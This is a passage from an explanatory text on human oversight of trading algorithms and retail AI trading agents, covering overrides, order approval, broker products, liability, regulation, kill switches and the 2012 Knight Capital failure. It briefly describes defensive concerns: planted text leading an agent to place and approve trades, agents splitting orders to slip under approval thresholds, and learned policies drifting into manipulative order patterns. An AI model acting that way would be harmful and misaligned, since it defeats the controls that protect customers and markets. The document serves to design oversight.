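Some firms use opaque models anyway. In *Toward a sociology of machine learning explainability* (2022), Borch and Bo Hee Min studied a firm that traded on the predictions of a deep neural network, a model with so many interacting parts that people can't directly trace how it reaches a prediction. The staff tried to explain the predictions through continuing interaction with the system, sometimes describing it in human terms and sometimes adapting their own thinking to how it worked.

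These studies show what practitioners consider good conduct and how they make sense of their systems. They don't measure whether the traders' interventions made or lost money, and the last one covers a single firm.

### Who may override, and on what grounds

An override is any action by which a person changes, pauses or replaces what the agent is doing. The best reason to override is having relevant information that the agent lacks. For example, a client may have phoned to say that the rest of the order is no longer urgent, or the algorithm's data may not include a takeover rumor. Evidence of a fault and market conditions the algorithm wasn't built for are also good reasons. A bad result yesterday or a price that has moved the wrong way is a poor reason, unless the trader can explain why the algorithm would handle the rest of the order badly.

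A firm might set the following rules.

| Override | Who may do it | Grounds | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the agent | Any trader on the desk | Any suspicion of a fault | Reason, as soon as the agent has stopped |
| Change its pace within a narrow range | The trader responsible for the order | Information the agent lacks | Reason and expected saving, before the change |
| Take over the order by hand | The same trader, with the head of the desk for large orders | Conditions the agent was not built for | Reason, expected saving and the agent's plan, before the takeover |
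| Restart it after a fault | Someone outside the desk | Staff have found and fixed the cause | Cause, repair and name of the approver |

The rules are loosest for pausing an agent because a needless pause usually costs little, while a missed fault can be very expensive. But pausing can leave the firm exposed if the agent has bought shares and not yet sold the futures meant to hedge them, so the trader also needs a plan for the unfinished part.

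Limiting the size of changes may work better than limiting their number. In the airline version of the *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* experiment, some people could change any 10 of the model's 20 forecasts by any amount, while others could move every forecast by up to five ranks. About three quarters of each group chose the model. The people with 10 unlimited changes made larger adjustments and were no more accurate overall than those who couldn't change anything. Those limited to five ranks did somewhat better, though the difference was only marginally significant. A trading desk could similarly let traders move an algorithm's participation rate between 8 and 12 percent of market volume, rather than giving each of them ten unrestricted overrides a month.

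Traders should record their reasons for an override before they know the result. In *Who Leads the Trade?*, Kovalchuk ran 1,320 trials with 88 people in a trading simulator and found a robust self-serving bias in how participants assigned responsibility. A trader who writes down the reason a week later may remember a successful override as insight and a failed one as the algorithm's fault. The record should also include the agent's settings and its remaining plan, since nobody can judge the override without knowing what it replaced.

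### Do the overrides help?

Suppose a desk handles 20,000 orders, and its traders override the algorithm on 2,000 of them. The overridden orders cost 18 basis points on average and the rest cost 8. Traders tend to intervene in difficult orders, which would have been expensive anyway, so the 10-basis-point difference doesn't measure the effect of overriding. To measure that, the firm would need to know what the same 2,000 orders would have cost if the algorithm had handled them, which it can't observe.

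Comparing a trader's results before and after an override is misleading too. Traders often step in after a run of expensive orders. Such a run is partly bad luck, so the next few orders will usually be cheaper even if the trader does nothing.

One remedy is to randomize which overrides go ahead. A trader who wants to override the algorithm flags the order and records the reason, and software then assigns the order to the trader or the algorithm at random, with equal odds. As with a randomized algo wheel, any difference in cost between the two groups beyond chance should then come from the override.

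| Orders | Number | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never flagged | 18,000 | 8 basis points |
| Flagged, and the trader took over | 1,000 | 18 basis points |
| Flagged, and the algorithm continued | 1,000 | 21 basis points |

The overrides now appear to save 3 basis points. But if costs vary by 50 basis points from order to order, the 95 percent range for the saving runs from −1.4 to 7.4, so the overrides might still be harmful. If subtracting market movements halves the variation to 25 basis points, the range narrows to between 0.8 and 5.2, which is reasonable evidence that the traders are helping.

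The experiment costs money if the traders are right. A saving of 3 basis points on a $300,000 order is $90, so leaving 1,000 such orders to the algorithm costs $90,000. A broker that runs the test on clients' orders has to consider its duties to those clients. It can reduce the cost by leaving only one flagged order in ten to the algorithm, but then needs about 2.8 times as many flagged orders for the same precision.

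Traders may also override the random assignment. Suppose they take over 200 of the 1,000 orders that the software assigned to the algorithm. The firm should still count those 200 in the algorithm's group, although this shrinks the measured saving from 3 to about 2.4 basis points if those orders are typical. Dropping them would be worse because traders probably took over the orders that were going badly, so the algorithm would look better than it was.

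A firm shouldn't randomize overrides when a trader suspects a runaway algorithm or a broken price feed. This exception limits what the firm can learn from the experiment, since the most valuable overrides may be the ones that prevent a rare disaster. If overrides prevent one $500,000 loss in every 2,000 flagged orders, they save an average of $250 per flagged order, more than the $90 from ordinary savings. But if the firm left 1,000 such orders to the algorithm, there would be a 61 percent chance that no such loss occurred. Simulated failures are a better test of whether traders catch these cases.

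A cheaper method is to have the algorithm keep generating simulated child orders after the trader takes over, then compare their simulated costs with the trader's actual costs. This works tolerably well for small orders. For large ones, the trader's orders have already moved the prices that the simulation uses, and the simulated fills have the same flaws as in paper trading.

### Losing the skill to intervene

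Even a good override policy depends on people who can still trade without the agent. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a process can make its human operators more important while making them less able to do their job. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave people the rest, including taking over when the machine fails. Operators who rarely control the process by hand lose their skill, but have to take over in abnormal conditions that demand more skill than usual. Bainbridge also cited studies suggesting that even a motivated person can't stay attentive to a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour.

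The argument applies closely to trading. A trader who used to work 40 orders a day by hand and now takes over 1 percent of them gets about two a week to practice on, and those are likely to come on the worst days. Bainbridge also warned that early automated plants relied on skills that operators had learned by doing the work manually, and that their successors would lack them. A trader who joined a desk last year may never have sold a large block of shares without an algorithm.

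Firms can reply that specialists should do the monitoring. If ten traders each take over two orders a week, two specialists could handle ten each instead. They would see far more failures than an ordinary trader, and drills could add failures that haven't happened yet. In a drill, the firm might freeze a price feed in the test environment and time how long the specialists take to notice it, stop the algorithm and finish the order by hand.

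This answers much of the objection about practice but less of the objection about attention, because the specialists still spend most of their time watching systems that work. Choosing suspicious people for the job may not help. Lee and See describe an experiment on automation of constant reliability in which people who scored high on a complacency scale detected 53.4 percent of the failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7 percent. Specialization also creates a weakness when the specialists are away, as Citigroup's were during the 2022 error.

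Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in each shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. A trading firm can do the first by giving traders a random 2 percent of ordinary orders to work by hand. If those orders cost 4 basis points more than the algorithm's, the firm's average cost rises by 0.08 basis points, or $80,000 a year on $10 billion of trading. This keeps traders in practice and lets the firm compare them fairly with the algorithm on ordinary orders. Traders still need drills for crises, because a random sample of ordinary orders will rarely include one.

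## Approving each order or giving standing permission

A person can override an agent that is already trading, or step in earlier by requiring approval for each order (level 5 on the ten-level scale) instead of granting standing permission (level 7 or above). Professional desks have long granted standing permission for child orders because there are too many to approve individually. Private investors began to face this choice in 2026, when several brokers let customers connect language-model agents to live accounts.

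### What asking costs

If an agent proposes 200 orders a day and its owner spends 30 seconds on each, approval takes well over an hour:

200 × 30 seconds = 6,000 seconds = 100 minutes

Prices move while an order waits for approval. A stock whose daily returns have a standard deviation of 2 percent typically moves about 7 basis points in 30 seconds, or 3 cents on a $40 share. If the agent proposes all 200 orders at the opening and the owner reviews them one at a time for 30 seconds each, the last one waits 100 minutes. The stock typically moves about 1 percent in that time.

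These moves go both ways, so the delay costs little on average unless the agent's orders predict where the price is heading, in which case it is expensive. An agent that proposes buying on good news at 9:35 and gets approval at 10:30 pays a price that other buyers have already pushed up. A limit price prevents that but exposes the order to adverse selection.

An investor who rebalances once a month can approve ten orders in five minutes, and a price change of a few cents a share in that time hardly matters. The burden of approving each order therefore depends more on how often the agent trades than on how sophisticated it is.

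### When approval is a real check

Approval prevents mistakes only if the person can recognize a bad order and would refuse it. A customer who asks for $200 of Ford stock and sees an order for $2,000 will probably notice. A customer who asks for little-known companies in the AI supply chain and sees an order for 140 shares of one of them at $14.20 can check the cost, but judging whether the company is a good choice would take the research that the customer wanted the agent to do. Approval is therefore much better at catching errors in carrying out an instruction than errors of judgment.

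Owners who have to approve many orders get tired and miss more mistakes. Suppose 1 percent of an agent's orders are wrong. An owner who reads two orders a day and catches 80 percent of the mistakes lets through about one a year. If the agent sends 200 orders a day and the owner catches only 5 percent of the mistakes, about 40 get through every month. A professional trader at Citigroup dismissed hundreds of warnings at once, and private customers are unlikely to be more patient.

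The broker's software should produce the figures on the approval screen from the order itself, because a summary written by the agent can repeat a mistake in the order. The customer should confirm somewhere the agent can't reach, since planted text that causes the agent to place a trade might also cause it to approve the order. An approval should lapse if the price has moved much since the agent asked for it.

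An approval that has become a formality still makes it harder for the customer to argue later that the trade was the agent's doing.

### Arrangements in between

Most of the useful arrangements lie between approving everything and approving nothing. The examples below are for an account with $10,000 in it.

| Arrangement | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Approval above a size | The agent asks before any order of $500 or more | It splits a $2,000 purchase into five orders of $400 |
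| Approval above a running total | The agent asks once the day's orders exceed $1,000 | It makes a small bad trade every day |
| Pre-set rule | The customer approves one rule, and the agent applies it without asking | The agent reads the rule differently |
| Time-limited permission | The agent trades freely until Friday's close, then needs a renewal | The customer renews out of habit |
| Time to veto | The agent displays each order for 60 seconds, then sends it | The customer is asleep |

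A size threshold saves a lot of time when most orders are small. If 190 of the 200 daily orders are for $20 and ten are for $500, approving only the large ones takes five minutes and covers 57 percent of the money.

Pre-set rules need more care than they seem to. One of Robinhood's sample instructions tells an agent to buy $100 of a made-up stock every time it falls 2 percent or more in a day. The customer presumably means one purchase a day. But if the stock stayed down that much for three hours, an agent that checked every minute could try to buy 180 times and spend $18,000. The rule needs a limit on the number of purchases, which the customer may not think of until afterwards.

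Some instructions that look like rules give the agent much more discretion than others. Interactive Brokers suggests telling an agent to close any position that falls 15 percent below its cost. The customer can predict what that instruction will do, and an ordinary stop order does nearly the same thing without a language model. The broker also suggests having the agent manage a list of ten leading AI stocks and refresh it weekly, which leaves the choice of stocks to the model.

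### What the brokers offer

When Robinhood (2026) opened its platform to customers' own agents in May, it required each customer to put money into a separate account. The agent could trade only in that account, and at first it could trade only shares. Customers get a notification of every trade and can disconnect the agent with one tap. The separate account limits how much the agent can lose, but it does not prevent the agent from leaking the customer's financial information. The agent can still read the balances, positions and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts, according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*.

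Approval was a weaker safeguard in that version. Robinhood promised order previews "when appropriate" and warned that an agent could trade without confirmation if the customer had told it to. If the requirement to ask first appears only in the agent's instructions, it is no more reliable than a spending limit written there.

In late September Robinhood added agents to its own app for all of its roughly 29 million customers, using models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reports that customers can limit how much the agent trades at a time. According to Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, approval of each order is on by default, but customers can switch it off. They have a reason to do so if they use the overnight strategies that Robinhood also promotes. For outside agents, the comparison site Finder reports that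 the approval setting is still rolling out and some customers don't have it. The 150,000 or more customers who had opened agent accounts by late September all used outside agents, so the new default did not cover them.

Chmiel (2026), in *Interactive Brokers Opens Accounts to Claude, Letting AI Draft Trades*, reported that in June Interactive Brokers let customers connect Anthropic's Claude but required them to approve every order by hand. Within months it let customers give an agent standing permission to trade autonomously, as its *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools* describes. The agent trades in a separate partition that the customer funds with cash. It can't borrow, sell short or buy penny stocks, and the broker slows down its orders. These limits don't apply to agents that work through a web browser, and the broker warns that linking one gives it full control of the account.

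To qualify, a customer must either approve and execute ten of the agent's trades over two weeks or pass a 12-question test. Interactive Brokers' *AI That Understands Your Portfolio* also lists a minimum of $100 per trade. Ten trades are weak evidence of reliability, because an agent that gets one order in 20 wrong has a 60 percent chance of producing ten good ones in a row. The requirement also counts only executed trades, so a customer could reject several bad proposals and still qualify. The test assesses only the customer. Both routes are probably better at helping customers understand the product than at testing the software.

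Customers of Scalable Capital, a Munich broker, can connect ChatGPT or Claude, but they approve orders in Scalable's app before execution, and agents never handle payments, according to the company's *Agentic Investing*. The assistant can't approve orders itself because approval happens outside the chat. Roberts reports that eToro, Public and Coinbase also let customers connect their own agents. B2Broker, which sells trading software to brokers, offers a choice between a read-only connection and full trading with no confirmation of individual actions.

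| Product | Approval | Main limit | How the customer stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinhood, in-app agents | On by default; can be switched off | Money in a separate account | Turns approval back on |
| Robinhood, outside agents | Not yet available to everyone | Money in a separate account | Disconnects the agent |
| Interactive Brokers, standard | Every order | The customer's own review | Declines the order |
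| Interactive Brokers, autonomous | None after qualifying | Cash in a partition, restricted products | Revokes access |
| Scalable Capital | In the broker's app | Read-only, restricted or full access | Switches off agent access |
| B2Broker's software, full access | None | The permissions of the connection | Disconnects the agent and revokes access |

Revoking an agent's access doesn't necessarily cancel its orders. At Interactive Brokers, pending and partly filled orders stay in place, although agents can only send orders that expire at the end of the day. B2Broker's *Full-access safety* warns that the broker can't instantly cancel an access token (the digital pass that lets the agent in) once the agent has it. A customer who disconnects an agent should also check for open orders.

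### When the agent's order binds the customer

The brokers' terms put responsibility on the customer. Robinhood tells customers that when an agent places the orders, all investment decisions are theirs and they assume all the risk. Interactive Brokers makes customers responsible for every order submitted through their accounts.

General contract law mostly leads to the same result. Software isn't a legal person, so courts attribute its actions to whoever set it to work. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, recognizes contracts that "electronic agents" form even if no person reviewed them. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled that a cryptocurrency exchange had no right to reverse trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market price. The judges considered what one side's programmer had known to decide whether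 that side had knowingly exploited a mistake. That approach works for a deterministic program like the one in the case, but it works poorly for a language model because nobody wrote the rule that produced the trade.

Suppose a customer tells an agent to spend at most $500 and it spends $5,000. The order arrived through a connection the customer had authorized, and the broker never saw the $500 limit, so the customer is probably bound by the order. The customer has a much better claim if the broker's own software was supposed to enforce the limit and let the order through. Brokers may try to exclude even that claim. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, which applied to employees who tested the in-app agent before its release, made them responsible for trades the agent placed while the approval setting wasn't working. It also made orders binding once Robinhood had received them, even if the employee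 then paused the agent.

Trades that result from planted text are harder to classify as authorized or unauthorized than trades made with a stolen password, which the customer did not authorize at all. A stranger caused the trade, but through an agent that the customer had chosen and connected. Roberts describes the liability for such failures as unclear.

A disclaimer can move losses to the customer, but it can't remove the broker's regulatory duties. The US Securities Exchange Act voids any contract term that waives compliance with the act or the SEC's rules under it, so the Market Access Rule's credit and price checks still apply to an agent's orders. LexBlog's *Agents at the gate* (2026) makes the broader point that responsibility and supervision become immediate questions once an AI assistant executes trades.

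If the agent's choices count as the broker's recommendations, an SEC rule called Regulation Best Interest requires the broker to act in the customer's best interest when it makes them. Roberts reports that Robinhood doesn't consider hosting an agent to be advice, and sees the customer as being like someone who asks the internet or a friend. This view is plausible for an outside agent that the customer found and connected, but less convincing for the in-app agents, because Robinhood selects the models and supplies the tools that connect them to the market. Those agents can also place orders, which a friend offering a stock tip usually can't do.

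### What lawmakers and regulators have done

Seven members of Congress sent the SEC 13 questions about these issues on 23 June 2026 and requested answers by 31 July (Foster and Sherman, 2026). They asked whether a customer's use of an outside agent changes any of the broker's duties, when an AI developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, and what liability developers bear. They also asked whether the SEC had required funding limits or trade approval, and whether it had assessed agents' tendency to act on invented or manipulated information. As of 13 August, the blog elmerdata.ai could find no public response, though it noted that the SEC had spoken about AI agents in finance on other occasions. The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* reports that FINRA, the US brokerage industry's own regulator, has warned about agents that act without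 human approval.

The board of Britain's FCA asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, to examine how AI could change retail finance by 2030. His report, *The Mills Review* (2026), describes an "autonomy spectrum". According to *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*, a summary by the law firm TLT, people who move along this spectrum stop performing tasks themselves and instead set boundaries, grant permissions and oversee outcomes. Unlike Parasuraman and colleagues' scale, which covers what the software does, the spectrum describes what is left for the person to do. That is a useful correction, because people who give standing permission must write a good mandate and check the results instead of approving each order.

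The review includes a consumer survey, and the FCA reports that people are already interested in AI agents for personal finance, but this is weak evidence that they understand the authority they would be granting. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), the FCA will review within three to six months which activities need its authorization. The outcome could determine whether developers of outside agents need a license. The FCA's Consumer Duty, which requires firms to aim for good outcomes for retail customers, remains unchanged. PwC's *FCA-commissioned review sets seven-point AI agenda for retail finance* (2026) lists a trusted framework for AI agents among the recommendations.

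India regulates retail algorithms much more directly. Its securities regulator, SEBI, issued rules in February 2025 that applied in full from April 2026. They require every algorithmic order to carry an identifier from the exchange. The broker is legally the principal and an outside algorithm provider acts as its agent, even if the customer brought in the provider. Customers who write their own algorithms must register them only if they exceed a speed threshold. The exchanges set this threshold at 10 orders a second, far above the rate of an agent that sends 200 orders a day.

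SEBI also distinguishes algorithms whose logic users can see and reproduce from "black box" ones. Providers of black box algorithms must register as research analysts, keep a research report on each algorithm, and register the algorithm again whenever its logic changes. A commercial stock-picking agent built on a language model seems to fall in the black box category, and repeated registration would be awkward if the model's maker replaces it every few months.

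### Should everyone have one?

Supporters of wide access argue that professionals have had such tools for years. Robinhood's executives told Roberts that easy-to-use agents and financial data would give customers tools comparable to Wall Street's. Automation may also help people who would otherwise never get around to investing, as default execution did in the experiment by Lambrecht and colleagues. But the algorithm in that experiment was optimal, and nobody has shown that today's stock-picking agents are even good.

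One argument against standing permission is that a private customer lacks a trading firm's division of duties. At a firm, one person trades, another sets the limits and someone else can halt the trading. The customer has to do all three jobs, perhaps from a phone. Frequent trading is also a danger in itself. Brad Barber and Terrance Odean found that the US households that traded most from 1991 to 1996 earned 11.4 percent a year, while the market returned 17.9 percent. An agent makes frequent trading effortless, and a broker that earns money from trades does so even when its customers lose money.

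Agents may also bet too much. Fortune (2026) describes a study by the investment firm Elm in which AI models trading in a simulation were fairly good at choosing what to buy but poor at deciding how much. Their stock positions averaged 7 to 12 times their capital. An agent with positions worth 10 times its capital loses half its money if the market falls 5 percent, and the US market has moved by more than 5 percent on 23 days since 2000. A ban on borrowing prevents this mistake more reliably than having the customer approve each order. However, Interactive Brokers' partition still allows options, which can lose their entire value.

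So far the sums are small. Customers held more than $250 million in Robinhood's agent accounts by late October, according to 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), out of nearly $400 billion on the platform. Even if the number of accounts hadn't grown since September, the average account would hold less than $1,700. Roberts reports nearly 30 million agent transactions a day, which would be close to 200 per account on the same assumption. Because the accounts hold so little money, most of these transactions are probably requests for prices and balances rather than orders.

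Adoption figures don't measure whether customers are better off. Scalable Capital admits that it doesn't yet know whether access to AI assistants helps returns, according to The Next Web's *Scalable Capital connects €60bn of client assets to outside AI assistants*. A large broker could test whether approving each order helps by randomly varying how strongly it encourages new customers to keep approval on. If annual returns had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across accounts, and the encouragement changed average returns by 1 point, the broker would need about 6,300 accounts in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. It would need more if many agents bought the same stocks at the same time, but Robinhood already has over 150,000 accounts it could include.

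## Watching live trading and stopping it

Once an agent trades under standing permission, nobody reads its orders before they go out. Pre-trade controls block the worst orders, and people have to catch other bad ones by watching the agent trade. For example, when the volume-weighted algorithm is halfway through buying the 500,000 shares, the trader's screen might show the measures below, with illustrative figures.

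| Measure | Normal reading | Reading that sets off an alert | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 250,000 shares bought | 300,000 | The algorithm misses reports of fills and orders again |
| Loss across the desk | Under $400,000 | $800,000 | A faulty strategy, or just a bad day |
| Order rate | 20 a minute | 200 a minute | A loop |
| Cancellations | 8 in 10 orders | 99 in 100 | A stale price feed, or conduct that resembles manipulation |
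| Rejections | Under 1 percent | 10 percent | A halted stock or an exhausted limit |
| Cost against forecast | Within 5 basis points over the last 100 parent orders | 10 above forecast | Other traders have spotted the algorithm's pattern |

The order rate can reveal within seconds that an algorithm is stuck in a loop, but the desk may need days to notice that its trading costs have risen. If costs vary by 50 basis points from order to order, the average of 100 orders is still uncertain by about 5 basis points.

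Loss limits are hard to set because markets cause losses even when the agent is working properly. If a desk holds $20 million of a stock whose daily returns have a standard deviation of 2 percent, one standard deviation is $400,000. A limit at that level would set off a false alarm on roughly one day in six. A limit of $800,000 would set one off about once every two months, and a limit of $1.2 million about once every three years. Real returns include more extreme days than this calculation assumes, so the highest limit would set off false alarms more often.

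### What EU law requires during and after trading

Four articles of RTS 6, the European Commission's technical standard, cover most of this work.

| Article | What the firm must be able to do | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| 12, kill functionality | Cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all venues | Immediately |
| 13, surveillance | Detect possible market manipulation in its own and its clients' trading | Alerts by the start of the next trading day, or by its end if the process is manual |
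| 16, real-time monitoring | Detect signs of disorderly trading, including across markets | Alerts within five seconds of the event |
| 17, post-trade controls | Track its exposure and check its records against other firms' | Continuously, and in real time if the other firms supply data that fast |

Article 16 requires both the trader in charge of the algorithm and an independent team to watch it. The independent team can be the risk management function or another team that doesn't report to the trader. Regulators and venues must be able to reach these people at all times, and the firm has to test its contact procedures, including those for outside trading hours.

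If an alert takes five seconds to appear, a runaway agent buying $200,000 of stock a second has already bought $1 million, and it will have bought $13 million if someone takes another minute to stop it. A firm therefore needs to decide in advance what happens when nobody responds. For example, an alert about the order rate could appear on both the trader's and the risk manager's screens, and software could pause the algorithm if neither acknowledges it within 30 seconds. At Citigroup in 2022, the desk covering for absent colleagues did not escalate 284 alerts, and no automatic action followed.

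Surveillance under Article 13 can be slower because manipulation is usually visible only as a pattern. An agent might repeatedly enter large buy orders, sell shares at the resulting higher price, and then cancel the buy orders. A learned policy could adopt this pattern simply because it was profitable in training. The surveillance system must be able to replay past orders so that staff can examine such a sequence. The firm must also review the system every year for false alarms and missed cases.

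### Checking the records against each other

Every measure on the trader's screen depends on accurate records. If the algorithm's log shows 249,500 shares bought but the exchange's record shows 250,000, the algorithm probably missed the report of a 500-share fill. It will then buy 500 shares too many unless someone corrects the log. Article 17 requires firms to reconcile their logs of orders and exposures with information from venues, brokers, clearing firms and data providers.

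The second record has to come from a source other than the algorithm. If the monitoring screen takes its figures from the algorithm's log, the two will match even when both are wrong. A language-model agent's summary of its trades has the same problem because the model generates it, so the firm should take the position from the broker's confirmations.

Matching totals can hide errors as well. An agent that mistakenly buys $5 million of one stock and sells short $5 million of another has a net position of zero, but it can still lose money if the two prices move apart. The firm needs to compare individual trades and watch gross positions, which add short sales to purchases instead of subtracting them.

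### What happens when someone presses the kill switch

For example, an agent might buy shares and sell stock index futures to protect against a fall in the market. At 11:00, when the risk manager decides to stop it, the agent holds $12 million of shares, has sold $7 million of futures, and has 40 open orders to buy another $3 million of shares.

1. The order gateway blocks new orders from the agent. If the firm cancelled the open orders first, the agent might treat them as unfilled and send replacements.
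2. The firm sends cancellations for the 40 orders. Orders worth $400,000 fill before the cancellations reach the exchange.
3. The exchange confirms the rest. Staff phone about any order that has no confirmation.
4. Staff compare the firm's records with the broker's and the exchange's. The agent has left $12.4 million of shares against $7 million of futures.
5. Someone decides what to do with the unprotected $5.4 million, which loses $54,000 for each 1 percent that the market falls.
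6. After staff have found and fixed the fault, someone outside the desk authorizes a restart.

The fifth step is often the hardest, because the quickest way to repair the hedge is to sell another $5.4 million of futures, and a switch that blocks all the firm's trading also blocks that sale. The switch may also cancel protective orders, such as an order to sell if the price falls below a certain level. A firm may therefore hesitate to use the switch if it has no way to stop only part of its trading.

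Article 12 partly addresses this by requiring the firm to be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so it can cancel one agent's orders and leave the others. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) explains that a firm with several trading systems can combine switches with procedures instead of using one piece of software or a single button, provided that one decision can lead to the immediate withdrawal of all its orders or any subset. Article 14 also requires a policy on using the switch, other ways to manage the remaining orders and positions, and a way to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading. The firm must test these arrangements every year.

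Stopping an agent can itself disrupt the market if the agent is a market maker, which continuously offers to buy and sell. Suppose three market makers each offer 10,000 shares close to the current price. If one stops, a third of those shares disappear, but if all three stop automatically at the same level of volatility, other traders lose all 30,000 when they most want to trade. In the mathematical model in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026), market makers also leave all at once when traders who follow the last price move control enough capital, and they return only after that capital has fallen well below the level at which they left. The model is highly simplified, but the delay is plausible because a firm that has just pressed its kill switch will want to know what went wrong before it trades again.

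### Who or what should trigger the stop

Automatic triggers are much faster than people, but they also stop agents that are working properly. Suppose a trigger does this twice a month and each false stop costs $5,000 in delayed trades, or $120,000 a year in total. If the agent that buys $200,000 of stock a second runs away and no position cap intervenes, the trigger stops it after five seconds, when it has bought $1 million of stock. A person who takes ten minutes stops it after it has bought $120 million. If the price then falls 1 percent, the firm loses $10,000 with the trigger and $1.2 million without it. The trigger pays for itself if such an incident happens more than about once in ten years.

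People are better than software at noticing problems that no threshold covers. The Citigroup trader, for example, realized something was wrong when they saw a short position where there should have been a long one. People are also better at judging whether stopping an agent would break a hedge. It is therefore sensible to let software pause an agent, as any trader on the desk may, and leave the restart to a person.

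The kill switch, like a spending limit, belongs in the order gateway, where it doesn't depend on a language model following an instruction.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how Knight, a broker that handled about 10 percent of all trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million in one morning. Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the SEC's findings.

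The fault had been in Knight's order router, SMARS, for years. SMARS split parent orders into child orders and sent them to trading venues. It still contained an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had once counted the shares bought for each parent order to determine when to stop. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and never tested whether Power Peg still worked.

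In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a new program for retail orders at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on each order) that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July, Knight installed the code on its servers in stages, but a technician missed one of the eight. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check, and nobody did.

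Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market open at 9:30 on 1 August, a Knight system sent staff 97 automatic emails that referred to SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they came in.

When trading began, seven servers handled the new retail orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg. It had no working counter, so it kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. Another part of Knight's order system had recorded that they were complete but didn't pass the information to SMARS.

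| Knight's trading in about 45 minutes | |
|---|---|
| Parent orders involved | 212 |
| Executions | More than 4 million |
| Shares traded | More than 397 million, in 154 stocks |
| Unwanted purchases | About $3.5 billion, in 80 stocks |
| Unwanted short sales | About $3.15 billion, in 74 stocks |
| Loss | More than $460 million |

The orders also moved the market. In 37 stocks, Knight made up more than half of all trading, and prices moved by more than 10 percent.

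Soon after the opening, senior staff saw a large position building in an account that Knight used for trades its systems couldn't match to an order. The account had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could block an order. Knight's main risk screen showed positions without their limits, so anyone using it had to know the limits by heart. The screen gave no automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account collected trades from several sources, staff also couldn't quickly tell where the position came from.

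Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technology staff tried to find the problem while SMARS was still trading, and they made it much worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Orders arriving at those servers then activated Power Peg too.

Several simple measures could have prevented all this, such as a second technician checking the installation or someone reading the emails. A cap on the firm's gross position that automatically blocked further orders would have limited the loss whatever the cause. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $148 million a minute on average, so a cap of $100 million would have stopped the router after some 40 seconds. If Knight had still lost 7 percent of the position, the loss would have been about $7 million. The next best control would have been a clear instruction to disconnect the router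 within five minutes, which would have limited the loss to about $51 million on the same assumption.

The cap would have had to apply to Knight's gross position, because its purchases and short sales largely offset each other. Its net position at the end was only about $350 million, a twentieth of the gross figure. The cap would also have had to include orders sent but not yet filled, which Knight's existing position limits did not count.

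Knight did have controls that automatically shut down some strategies in one of its trading groups when their losses exceeded a limit. It had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks kept using data from a disaster drill after real trading resumed, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed the system involved without asking whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in the agency's first case under the Market Access Rule. By then Knight's parent company had merged with another trading firm, GETCO.

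### Stopping a whole market

Knight had all the information it needed inside the firm, but no single firm can see whether its agents are selling at the same time and for the same reason as everyone else's. Exchanges and regulators have some tools for that situation.

Many exchanges offer their own kill switches, which cancel a member's orders at the exchange, and a related setting that cancels them automatically if the member's connection drops. EU rules require trading venues to be able to cancel orders when a member can't delete its own, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after a suspension. Exchange kill switches work even if the member's computers have failed. But each exchange sees only its own market, so an agent that splits its orders evenly among five exchanges may look unremarkable at all of them.

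Circuit breakers halt trading for everyone. In the US, a fall of 7 percent in the S&P 500 index from the previous day's close halts all stock trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 13 percent does so again, and a fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day. The 7 and 13 percent halts apply only before 3:25 p.m. Market-wide halts occurred on four days in March 2020. Separate rules pause trading in a single stock for five minutes if its price gets stuck at the edge of a permitted band.

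A halt gives people time to find errors and bring in new buyers, but it comes after prices have fallen, and anyone whose hedge has failed can't fix it while trading is stopped. Traders who expect a halt may also rush to sell before it begins. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker with a 5 percent threshold in January 2016, and it halted trading on two of its first four days. The authorities then suspended the breaker, which many observers blamed for making the selling worse.

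Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned that AI agents that respond alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility in a crisis. In *Agents of change*, a speech at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra, she raised the possibility of guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. This was a question for research rather than a proposed rule. The Bank is working with the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements on Project Logos, which uses simulations to learn which features of an agent's design lead to herding.

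Breeden also said that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action is "unlikely to be realistic", and that more sophisticated governance may be needed. That is hard to dispute for trading, where approving orders soon becomes a formality. But one person can still decide to stop an agent, even one that sends thousands of orders a minute.

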